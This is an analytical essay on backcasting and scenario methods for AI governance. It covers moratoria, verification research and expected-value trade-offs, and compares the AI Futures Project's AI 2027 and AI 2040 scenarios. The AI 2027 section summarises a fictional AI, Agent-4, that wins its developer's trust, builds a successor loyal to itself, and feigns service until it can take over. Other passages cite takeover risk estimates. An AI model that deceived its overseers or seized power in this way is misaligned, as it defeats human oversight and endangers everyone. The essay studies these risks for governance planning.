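A planner choosing between the leviathan and an ordinary moratorium should compare their chances of failure. Convergence Analysis offers a rule of thumb that does not work, because it compares the leviathan's chance of failure with the moratorium's chance of success. It considers the leviathan a bad bet if the first very powerful AI system is more likely to have harmful goals than the moratorium is to succeed. Suppose the chance of harmful goals is 40% and the moratorium's chance of success is 30%. The rule favours the moratorium, even though it would fail 70% of the time and the leviathan would fail 40% of the time. The planner should also consider how bad each failure would be, since people might get a second try after a failed moratorium but would be unlikely to get one after handing control to a hostile AI system.

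The early nuclear debate shows why the end state and the route to it should be examined separately. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority that alone could make atomic bombs. Albert Einstein wanted a world government, a similar end state. But Russell suggested that the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, through "one or two wars" if necessary, while Einstein hoped that the Soviet bloc would eventually accept an offer to join. Einstein pointed out that a preventive war would require a ground invasion and leave Western Europe in ruins. This is a *path risk*, a way that a planned route to an end state could fail, and it is the kind that arises only if somebody tries the route.

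### From a moratorium back to a first action

Once the goal is clear, the planner describes the end state and the present in the same terms to see how they differ. Suppose she wants a moratorium in force by 2032. At the end of 2026, several American and Chinese companies are competing to build more capable systems, international cooperation is fragmented, and no treaty limits how powerful an AI system may be. She then starts from the end state, in the top row of this invented example, and works down to the earliest step.

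| Date | What must be true | Why the later step needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2032 | Nobody trains AI above the agreed limit | This is the end state |
| 2031 | Inspectors can enter every large data centre, and violators face agreed penalties | A limit that nobody enforces would not hold |
| 2030 | The United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips have ratified a treaty | Inspectors need a legal right to enter |
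| 2028 | Negotiators have a method for detecting forbidden training without exposing commercial or military secrets | Governments would otherwise refuse inspection |
| 2027 | Engineers are testing such methods in working data centres | A method that has never left the laboratory would not convince negotiators |

The next step is to check whether the plan is feasible. MarineSpecies Traits Wiki's *Backcasting*, a short method guide, separates physical, technological and socio-economic feasibility. Inspectors could probably find large data centres, so the plan looks physically feasible. Technological feasibility is harder. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so the treaty's limit would have to keep falling, perhaps until it applied to ordinary computers. Socio-economic feasibility may be the hardest, because each government has to give up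 a possible advantage while trusting its rivals to do the same.

The planner also has to check the date. If a company could build a prohibited system in 2030, this plan would succeed two years too late, and the planner would need a quicker route or a temporary measure that holds until the treaty is ready.

The last step is to assign the first actions to specific bodies with deadlines, such as "The science ministry will pay for an inspection trial in one data centre by December 2027", rather than "Develop verification technology", which commits no one. Wilson and colleagues found that researchers had written less about this step than about the earlier stages of backcasting, which often left the method with weak links to present policy. They suggested borrowing from decision analysis by stating what the decision is for, separating ends from means, and comparing the available actions against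 the ends. In the moratorium plan, inspection is only a means, and a ministry that forgets this might keep paying for inspection trials after any treaty has become impossible.

Decision analysis also suits a short horizon. Wilson and colleagues noted that it typically deals with problems less than five years away. Someone planning for 2032 should probably spend less time imagining the future than an energy planner would, and more time comparing actions she could take next year.

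Karl Schroeder, a novelist who has run backcasting sessions at conferences, writes in *Backcasting* that participants disagree about what success means, use the same words for different things, and skip steps, so that conspirators meet in a beer hall one year and seize power the next. An AI plan would skip steps in the same way if it included "the great powers sign a treaty" without explaining what changed their minds.

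His remedy is to set dates aside, list the features of the desired world, remove one or two, and ask what would make it easy for people in that slightly worse world to add them back. He tried this on a nine-feature plan for reviving democracy and found that the features could be added in more than one order. The same may be true of a moratorium. Engineers can test inspection methods while diplomats discuss penalties, but a planner who reads the calendar above too literally would make one group wait for the other.

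### Three attempts at backcasting AI

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-hour workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The organisers gave them two attractive versions of 2045. In *Rising Choir*, an AI platform lets billions of people vote directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties, and humanoid robots do more than 95% of daily tasks. In *The Singularis*, people with AI implants live happily alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

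Each group took one scenario and imagined having written a bestselling book in 2045 that explained how the world got there. A journalist interviewed the groups' representatives as if they were the authors. Over lunch, the groups considered historians' case studies of earlier technologies that had displaced workers, fed stock market bubbles or created monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

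In the morning, the *Singularis* group found a believable path to its scenario. Patients would demand implants for chronic diseases, regulators would approve them as treatments, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements. The *Rising Choir* group mostly criticized its scenario, including the claim that the world economy would grow twentyfold. That criticism was reasonable, since twentyfold growth between 2024 and 2045 requires about 15% a year. In the afternoon, both groups discussed institutions. They worried that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and that a few companies would dominate it, and they called for more flexible regulation and more cooperation between countries.

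Lempert and colleagues think the historical case studies helped broaden the discussion, but they did not test this, and a group that has spent a morning criticising a scenario might well move on in the afternoon anyway. They suggest testing this in future by giving the case studies to only some groups.

The workshop deliberately set aside existential risk, which limits what it can contribute to a theory of victory. *The Singularis* lists existential hazards from AI among its society's continuing struggles, so it would fail Convergence Analysis's first test. In *Rising Choir*, "regulatory and developmental limits" prevent AGI from ever arriving. For someone worried about losing control of AI, those limits are the most important part of the story, but in the discussion that Lempert and colleagues report, nobody asked how they came about.

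In the summer of 2022, AI experts from business, universities and civil society in Hungary met for two days to plan over a longer period. On the first day, they wrote headlines from an ideal future, which the organisers combined into a single vision and sent back to them for correction. On the second, they set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out the steps needed by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The organisers then mapped the argument, drawing an arrow wherever participants had described one factor as influencing another.

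The map separated aims from preconditions. Individual well-being had ten arrows pointing at it, more than any other factor, and the participants treated it as the purpose of the whole system. The preconditions had arrows leading out but none leading in. They included continued human oversight, public participation, and open-source AI whose workings anyone could examine. The participants also wanted decentralised ownership and less emphasis on profit.

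Open-source AI is an awkward precondition for a moratorium, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The panel was working toward a different end state, so it needed different preconditions. Its timetable is also odd for AI, because its first two sets of steps are dated 2025 and 2040, and many people now expect the most important decisions to fall between those years.

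The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two AI pathways to 2035 in August 2025. In the *Tool AI* pathway, people get most of the hoped-for benefits of AGI from powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act alone. The *d/acc* pathway is a version of defensive acceleration that also stresses decentralisation and democracy. The institute says two people wrote both pathways, using interviews and feedback from 13 experts for each, and turned key milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

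These are less purely normative than the other two exercises. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as neither predictions nor endorsements. But they serve much the same purpose as a backcast, because the institute chose futures it hoped would broaden people's sense of what to aim for and worked out the conditions each would need. The forecasting questions are a useful addition because a milestone that forecasters consider very unlikely marks a weak point in the path.

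The institute reported that nearly every expert it interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. The experts included Anthony Aguirre, who had already argued publicly for stopping short of superhuman general AI, which weakens this evidence. Readers found practical problems. One accepted much of the d/acc pathway's plan for local energy networks but objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that growing food in containers under artificial light was inefficient.

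### What kind of end state to choose

The same reader was surprised by the experts' enthusiasm for Tool AI, because only one of 39 people in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had supported banning AI agents. His question had implied a permanent ban. One of the project's organisers replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would give society time to prepare and leave open the option of building AGI later.

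An intermediate end state like this is easier to reach because it does not have to last. A yearly risk of 0.1% for ten years adds up to about 1%, the same as 0.01% a year for a century. A ten-year ban might need to cover only large data centres, while a permanent one would eventually have to cover smaller computers too. People also don't have to agree on the ideal society beforehand. Convergence Analysis suggests that a secure world could begin with a "long reflection", a period for working out what relationship with AI people want. The philosopher William MacAskill uses *viatopia* to mean an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The course of events recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* likewise postpones superintelligence without ruling it out.

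The danger is that the interim state ends too early or too late. A pause that lapses after ten years of little progress on safety has mostly postponed the problem. A pause may also last too long, because whoever enforces it may find reasons to keep their powers. A planner who chooses an interim state should therefore also specify what has to happen before it ends, and who decides that it has happened.

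Planners also have to decide how much detail to include in the desired outcome. *Rising Choir* describes one world vividly, down to a woman who adjusts household robots for a living. Convergence Analysis lists conditions that many different worlds could satisfy. The Natural Step, a sustainability organisation, also works backward from a list, made up of principles that any sustainable society would have to meet.

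Vivid pictures of a desired future provoke useful objections. The *Singularis* group questioned the ten-hour working week because some people enjoy work or the status it brings, an objection that would probably not have come up if the scenario had promised only "well-being". But every added detail is another thing the plan has to achieve, and people who reject the robots may reject the whole plan. A list of conditions avoids this problem, but conflicts between the conditions may go unnoticed. For example, a world secure enough to prevent any dangerous AI project might need so much surveillance that it no longer keeps people's options open. A sensible compromise is to plan from the list and write one or two pictures to check that the conditions are compatible.

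A planner who works backward from several end states can act before people agree on goals. Lempert and colleagues hope to find near-term policies that fit many desirable futures, and Convergence Analysis prefers actions that support several theories of victory, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. Better technical expertise in government would also support several theories, since officials need it to inspect data centres, supervise a leviathan or decide which technologies are defensive.

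Looking for actions that serve several theories only works up to a point, because some theories conflict. A government that wants a leviathan needs to build the most powerful AI system first, which a moratorium would forbid. Convergence Analysis accepts that if few actions serve several theories, it may be better to commit to one. It also urges organisations to state which theory they prefer, so that others can at least see where plans conflict.

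### Who chooses the end state

A desirable future reflects the values of the people who describe it, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Schroeder says that his plan for democracy, which includes wealth taxes and an economy that is no longer capitalist, is "obviously biased by my personal politics". A reader who disagrees with his economics has little use for the steps he proposes. The same bias is harder to see in AI plans because "safety" sounds like something everybody wants. Existential security, for example, puts survival and future choice first, but somebody who has just lost a job to AI may want a goal that includes her income.

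Another worry is whose goals are considered. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how three groups imagine the future of AI and what their visions imply for governance. It recommends a pragmatic approach that moves beyond deterministic visions, in which the technology's course is already fixed. If the people defining the desired outcome assume that superintelligence is inevitable, they will leave out futures without it, even though many people might prefer one.

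One reply is that forward-looking methods also contain value judgements. The Centre for Future Generations decided that job losses did not need their own parameter, which affected what its readers would worry about. Backcasting at least states its main value judgement, the desired outcome, openly enough for people to dispute it.

A participatory approach would have a wider group define the desired outcome. *Backcasting as a tool to fostering a kaleidoscopic dialectic* argues that backcasting can challenge experts' monopoly on deciding what is reasonable and bring in people from different cultures and political traditions. The argument is theoretical, and the three AI exercises involved much narrower groups. Most participants in the Washington workshop already had links to RAND or the Long Run Institute. All but one of the Hungarian experts were men, and all were white. The Foresight Institute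 consulted 26 experts, many of them from technology companies and organisations.

Even if more people are invited, somebody still has to turn their answers into a text. In Hungary, the organisers wrote the combined vision, though the participants could correct it. In Washington, the participants did not write the futures. *Rising Choir* came from a competition for young professionals working in AI, while RAND staff wrote *The Singularis* and used ChatGPT and Claude to help edit both scenarios. Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own scenarios next time, even if it takes a second day, and suggest that later projects could use a citizens' assembly.

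## How the choice of method reorders the risks

The choice of method can change how a planner ranks risks, even if she learns nothing new about them. A risk that ranks high when she works forward from the present may hardly matter when she works backward from a goal.

### How each list gets its order

A planner using exploratory scenarios usually starts from futures in which her government does nothing new. She lists the harms in each and then decides which deserve attention first. Harms that appear in nearly every future tend to rank higher, as malicious use does in the British scenarios of 2026. So does any harm severe enough to dominate one future, such as the harm from the AI system with hidden goals in the Take-Off scenario.

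Harms that recur across scenarios lead naturally to advice about resilience, because a country can protect its hospitals' computers without knowing which future it will get. The Centre for Future Generations drew this lesson from its five scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* and called for more resilience in cybersecurity, economic structures, information and institutions.

A planner who works backward from an international agreement instead asks what could prevent each step of the route. *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI down, leads to a very different list of risks. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write it, ranks the dangers of slowing down for too long in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The largest is that the agreement falls apart, as several nuclear agreements have. The second is that a cheating government could train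 a dangerous military system on the roughly 1.5% of existing AI chips that inspectors might miss. The third is that technical progress would eventually let people train such systems on hardware small enough to hide.

These are path risks, since parties can break an agreement only after signing it, and hidden chips become a separate problem only once inspectors are watching the rest. A stricter plan raises much the same worry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely. They made verification a key part because the parties would not trust each other.

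Harms that do not affect the route, such as job losses, move down the list or off it. But deciding that a harm does not affect the route takes judgement. Convergence Analysis notes that smaller disasters can affect the risk of extinction indirectly. For example, misinformation might weaken society's ability to respond to other threats, while an accident might frighten people into taking precautions. Mass unemployment could bring down a government that had signed the agreement, which would put job losses back on the list as a path risk.

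### What each method leaves out

A policy-free baseline contains no treaty, so it cannot show anyone cheating on one. A planner has to imagine the treaty in some detail before asking whether a country would gain by cheating. AI 2040 does this. It estimates that a covert Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and judges that these odds would make the project not worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself. In that case, China might gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project never won.

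A precaution against one path risk can create another. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers and to keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient way to build superintelligence, and either could secretly use it.

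A backcast includes few unexpected events outside its planned route, because the planner is looking for what that route requires. AI 2040 also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good plan exists, but it does little to help a planner prepare for a president who uses the monitoring system against political opponents.

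Readers of Astral Codex Ten found other gaps. One wanted more discussion of what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Another imagined the government giving immigration officers a bigger budget and telling them to hunt for illegal data centres, and doubted that the officers would be able, or even willing, to avoid raiding innocent people. Abusive enforcement could hurt many people without stopping the plan, so a planner who looks only for obstacles to the plan could easily miss it. AI Futures Project argues that writing a policy out as a detailed story exposes unpleasant side effects as well as weak steps. It probably does, provided the writers think to include the people affected.

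A backcast along a single route also leaves out what happens if that route fails. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a forum post, lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, which is an invented figure, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held, and a 57% chance that Google would need another plan.

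Sometimes the two methods lead to opposite advice about the same measure. CFG values open-weight models because they prevent power from concentrating, although it wants strong defences against their misuse. For a planner working toward a moratorium, the same models are an obstacle. Writers who expect AI to behave like a normal technology, quoted by one of Alexander's readers, argue that limiting who has powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, and that open-source AI would do the reverse. They doubt that a compromise would work, so the planner has to judge which danger is more likely or worse.

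### Jobs or verification

Suppose a government can afford to prepare workers for job losses or to fund research on verifying an AI agreement, but not both. The values in this example are invented. Preparing workers is worth 6 units of benefit if nobody attempts an agreement, but only 2 if somebody does, because slower AI progress would give workers longer to adjust. The research is worth 0 without an attempt and 20 with one.

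A planner who uses a baseline with no agreement compares 6 for job losses with 0 for verification, and so puts job losses first. For a planner who works backward from an agreement, the figures are 2 and 20, so verification comes first. Each ranking is right for the assumed scenario, but neither planner has considered how likely that scenario is.

Let q be the chance that an agreement is attempted, and assume for now that neither programme affects it. The expected value of the job programme is 6(1 − q) + 2q = 6 − 4q, and that of the verification research is 20q. The two are equal when q is 0.25, so the verification research ranks first if q is higher than that.

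| Chance of an attempt (q) | Value of preparing for job losses | Value of verification research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (the baseline) | 6 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 4 | 10 |
| 100% (the backcast) | 2 | 20 |

Convergence Analysis suggests using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast, and here the question is whether q is above or below 25%.

In an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI 2040 team put the chance of their plan or something like it at 5 to 20%. With the invented values, job losses would rank first across that range. But governments may attempt agreements that fail or that look quite different from AI 2040, so the chance of an attempt should be higher, perhaps above 25%.

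The values are also debatable. In AI 2040, the agreement does not save people's jobs: only 8% of Americans still have one by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. If preparing for job losses is worth 6 units with or without an agreement, the threshold rises from 25% to 30%. Halving the value of the research from 20 units to 10, with the other values at their original levels, raises the threshold further, to about 43%.

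### When research makes an agreement likelier

Governments might be more willing to attempt an agreement if they knew they could verify it. The research would then raise q, so q would depend on which programme the government chose, and the 25% threshold would no longer apply.

If q is 15% without the research, the job programme is worth 5.4 units. The research would have to raise q to 27% to match that, since 20 × 0.27 = 5.4.

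This still leaves out the value of the attempt itself. Let W be how much better the world is with an attempt than without one, before counting any help from the research. If the research raises the chance of an attempt from q₀ to q₁, its total value is 20q₁ + W(q₁ − q₀). If the chance rises from 15% to 20% and W is 40, the total is 4 + 2 = 6 units. The research is now worth more than the job programme, although an attempt is still unlikely.

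W could also be negative. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if an agreement collapsed after years of chip production, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, AI 2040 co-author Thomas Larsen reports a similar criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the extra chips "dry tinder". Larsen suggests working out a version of the plan that limits chips more than algorithms. If an unaided attempt would leave the world 20 units worse off, the research in the example is worth only 3.

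People disagree about whether verification research would raise q at all. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, so a government that waited for a crisis to start might have nothing ready to offer its rival. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

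Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the main obstacle is bargaining over power. The US and Chinese governments would have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sees frontier research and who inspects sites linked to the military. Washington would be most likely to refuse the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up.

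If Friedman is right, the chance of a political bargain limits how much verification research can help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two governments can strike a bargain, and that they will attempt an agreement only if verification is also ready. Research that raises the chance of readiness from 50% to 90% then raises q from 10% to 18%, and even perfect verification could not raise it above 20%. With these invented figures, the research would beat the job programme only if W were above 25.

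### Planning only for worlds where success is possible

Some people reject this kind of averaging. They might argue that if an agreement is the only way to avoid catastrophe, a planner should assume that one is possible and prepare for it, because if it isn't, nothing she does will matter.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish borrows a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is slightly behind can try to limit the damage, but this almost always fails for a player who is far behind. That player does better to work out which cards could still win the game, and to play as if one of them will come, even if that is unlikely. A commenter on AI Futures Project's plan applies this to policy, arguing that most effort should go into unlikely futures "in which we get lucky". For example, political will to slow AI down might appear suddenly, and somebody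 would need to have a plan ready.

*continue working on hard alignment don't give up*, a 2023 forum post, compares options by multiplying the probability of each kind of world by the value people could achieve in it. A world where no one's actions make a difference adds the same amount to every option's total, so ignoring it cannot change the ranking.

But some work may be worth doing even in a world without victory. In the example above, preparing for job losses is worth 6 units if nobody attempts an agreement. If q is 10% and the research does not affect it, a planner who considers only the world with an agreement will choose the research, which has an expected benefit of 2 units, over the preparation, which has an expected benefit of 5.6.

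For someone who cares only about preventing extinction, AI is like a card game in which a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one, so a player who is far behind can stop limiting the damage. But a health minister would still want to limit the damage, because they would much rather have an AI-assisted epidemic that kills ten thousand people than one that kills ten million.

A planner may also be wrong about which worlds are winnable. The 2023 post was about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Its author objected to people acting as if alignment were easy because they believed everyone was doomed if it was hard. The author thought the hard worlds were likely enough, and a plan for them workable enough, to be worth the effort. One commenter replied that "it doesn't seem like we live in a hard alignment world". Another expected the hard problem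 to hit "like a train in 3 to 12 months". If the two commenters each planned only for the worlds they thought winnable, they would probably abandon different ones.

*Success without dignity*, another forum post, tells a story in which people avoid catastrophe. Its author thinks that almost any outcome becomes possible once aligned AI of roughly human level exists. If so, a planner who dismisses most futures as hopeless may be giving up on some that ordinary competent work could save.

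Ladish anticipated some of this. He warns against betting on "comfortable improbabilities", and thinks people without a promising plan should spend their time looking for one. But he considers it legitimate to work on something that any success would require, even if the other requirements will probably not be met. Verification research qualifies if every good outcome depends on an agreement, but not if a careful company could make AI safe without one.

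*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a reason to work on less fortunate worlds. Greenblatt, who later co-wrote AI 2040, compares five plans that require different amounts of political will. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, while Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

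Greenblatt's risk estimates show why perfecting the best plan may achieve little. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening (an invented figure), removing all of its remaining risk would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by 0.68. A campaign that makes international cooperation slightly more likely could therefore do about as much good as years of work to make that cooperation perfectly safe.

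### Salience and priority

An official reads Transformation Economy and puts job losses at the top of her list of priorities. Three days later, she attends a workshop on reaching an AI treaty and puts verification first instead. If she has learned nothing new about how likely a treaty is, how much damage either problem would do, or what either programme would achieve, her list has changed only because verification is now more prominent in her mind, and the new order is no better justified than the old one.

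The workshop could also give her a good reason to reorder her list. She might learn that monitoring equipment takes two years to develop and that negotiations could begin in three. That would strengthen the case for paying for the research now, even if she still thinks a treaty unlikely, because if she waits until one looks likely, it may be too late to start. Or she might hear about a risk she had never considered, such as hidden chips. Leaving it off the list had the same effect as valuing it at zero, so adding it is an improvement, but she still has to estimate how much it matters before ranking it.

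Larsen suggests further research but warns that many of the suggestions are relevant only in something like the world of AI 2040, where governments have already slowed AI down enormously. A ministry that copied the suggestions without the warning would be treating q as 1.

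## One team, both methods: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has written one long scenario about what it expected to happen with AI and another about what it thinks should happen. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy and stated that they were not recommending anything. *AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026, and the project calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Four people co-wrote both, so comparing the two gives some idea of how the same people set priorities under each method, although *AI 2027* is a forecast rather than a set of exploratory scenarios.

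### The two stories

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 forward in time. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would most likely come next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They had no particular ending in mind. The first one they reached was a disaster, so they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

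In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027. Its best system, Agent-4, makes research 50 times faster, but nobody at OpenBrain knows whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues. Agent-4 wins the company's trust and builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. The AI systems pretend to serve people until they are powerful enough to stop pretending, and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain pulls back and starts again with safer systems. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares this to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. People survive, but a few gain power that nobody can take away.

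AI 2040 starts in a similar world, except that superintelligence (AI that beats the best people at everything) is due in 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States makes a deal with China. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and send inspectors into each other's data centres. Companies have to publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts to work on alignment. In 2040 they give AI systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

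People would hardly notice this slowdown because they would still be getting richer quickly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor. Astral Codex Ten reports that the citizens' dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

AI 2040 recommends only the deal and the way governments carry it out, and its account of the effects is meant as a prediction. In the classification by Börjeson and colleagues, it is therefore a normative scenario that contains a what-if forecast (what will happen if governments make this deal?).

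### What each scenario puts first

The most serious dangers are much the same in both scenarios. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that Plan A addresses five problems, in order of importance: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorists with bioweapons or something similar. The two endings of AI 2027 had already illustrated the first two. Writing a plan mainly added path risks, which rank lower but create most of the new work.

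| | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | What will probably happen? | What should governments do, and what would follow? |
| Risks at the front of the story | AI that hides its goals takes over AI research; a few people control obedient AI; a close rival makes caution costly | The deal decays; a government runs a covert project; chips pile up and make any later race faster |
| Work this suggests | Monitor how companies use their best models internally; test whether models hide their goals; let outsiders see what companies are doing | Build inspection devices; track chips; develop audits that protect secrets; prepare a way to disable data centres |

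Because AI 2027 makes no recommendations, the work in its column is an inference from the plot.

Kokotajlo puts terrorists last on his list of risks, whereas malicious use appeared in all the British scenarios of 2026. The choice of method does not explain this difference. Kokotajlo describes misuse by weak actors as mostly manageable, with bioweapons as the exception, in his July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He ranks risks by how bad he thinks each outcome would be and how hard it is to prevent, and a risk can appear in every scenario without scoring highly on either.

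Separate supplements to AI 2040 detail two path risks, covert projects and the decline of the deal. The team considers decline much more likely. Under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone replying for the team put the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. Even if its organisers were good at diverting chips, such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The same person put the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by then at "more like 50%". On these figures, keeping governments committed deserves at least as much attention as catching cheats. Inspection helps with both, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to leave the deal.

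Verification looks fairly cheap. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare. The first inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Centres that only serve customers could have slow connections between their chips, which would make training models there very inefficient. Inspectors could then concentrate on the research centres.

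Some of the path risks come from the plan's own safeguards. In one episode of the scenario, researchers think they can build AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public under the plan, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, and a frantic debate follows. Safety tests before a model's release would be of little use if the model could gain new abilities afterwards, and the published breakthrough would also help any covert project.

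Each rival plan has a weakness. The team orders the plans by speed, and Plan D, an unrestrained race, is the fastest. Under Plan C, the United States slows a little for safety but stays ahead of China. Kokotajlo estimates the American lead at about six months, so the delay can last only a few months. Plan B adds measures to slow China, from strict export controls to sabotage and even military strikes, so it risks war. Plan S shuts down frontier development.

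The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues belongs to this last family. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project fears that governments would not stick to a complete halt for long. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan A would fail as written, but that trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

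### What the comparison can show

Method does not explain every difference between the two scenarios. They came out 15 months apart, and in that time coding agents spread quickly and the US government responded to Anthropic's Mythos model in a way that Zvi thinks would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead joined as authors for the second scenario, while Scott Alexander wrote some of it but is no longer listed as an author. Readers had also complained that AI 2027 offered no practical way forward, which gave the team a reason to stress practical measures whatever method it used.

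An episode from the drafting of AI 2040 is better evidence, because it happened within a single project. The AI Futures Project describes it in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post published while the scenario was still in progress. The team wanted the United States and China in it to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. According to the post, this also changed the team's current policy priorities.

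This is an example of backcasting, but it is one anecdote from people who were promoting detailed scenarios, and they may not have needed a story. Scher and colleagues also made verification central when they drafted their agreement. Specifying the agreement in enough detail to ask how it would work is probably what matters, and a writer can do that in a story, a treaty or a table.

### Scenario scrutiny

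In the team's test, called *scenario scrutiny*, someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best. A story about a treaty fails the test if the writer overlooks that the countries that signed it are probably looking for ways out.

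The proposal that America should beat China to AGI leaves out what America should do after it wins. AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what would happen next. If China declared a national emergency and expected to catch up within a year, America would need a plan for that year. Another proposal is to retrain displaced workers. Retraining made sense when machines took over particular tasks, but human-level AI could also do the jobs that people were retraining for.

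The team's most debatable example is legal liability. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead, and the threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that decision. But someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which the courts still function and liability makes companies more careful. AI Futures Project accepts this and thinks the argument should then be about which story is more plausible. For a modest measure, it suggests imagining a future in which the measure matters, then asking how much the writer had to change the default story.

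Passing the test is not enough. The post compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. A good blueprint does not win the contract by itself, but a client would be unwise to consider a firm without one.

AI Futures Project also admits to four costs:

- Readers get stuck on details, because a story does not show which parts its writers are confident about or which ones the argument depends on.
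- A story takes much longer to read than a list of principles, and officials are short of time.
- Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about whatever they glossed over.
- They may become too attached to one future, partly because people tend to find an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail.

The team recommends supplements, short summaries, outside reviewers and many more scenarios with different starting points. AI Futures Project has since called for detailed stories about competing plans, including an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project, with everyone else required to stay well behind it.

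Kokotajlo would like to go further and have opponents attack plans in war games. He told Lawfare about a Japanese rehearsal for the 1942 Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans had his ships waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result, reasoning that the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

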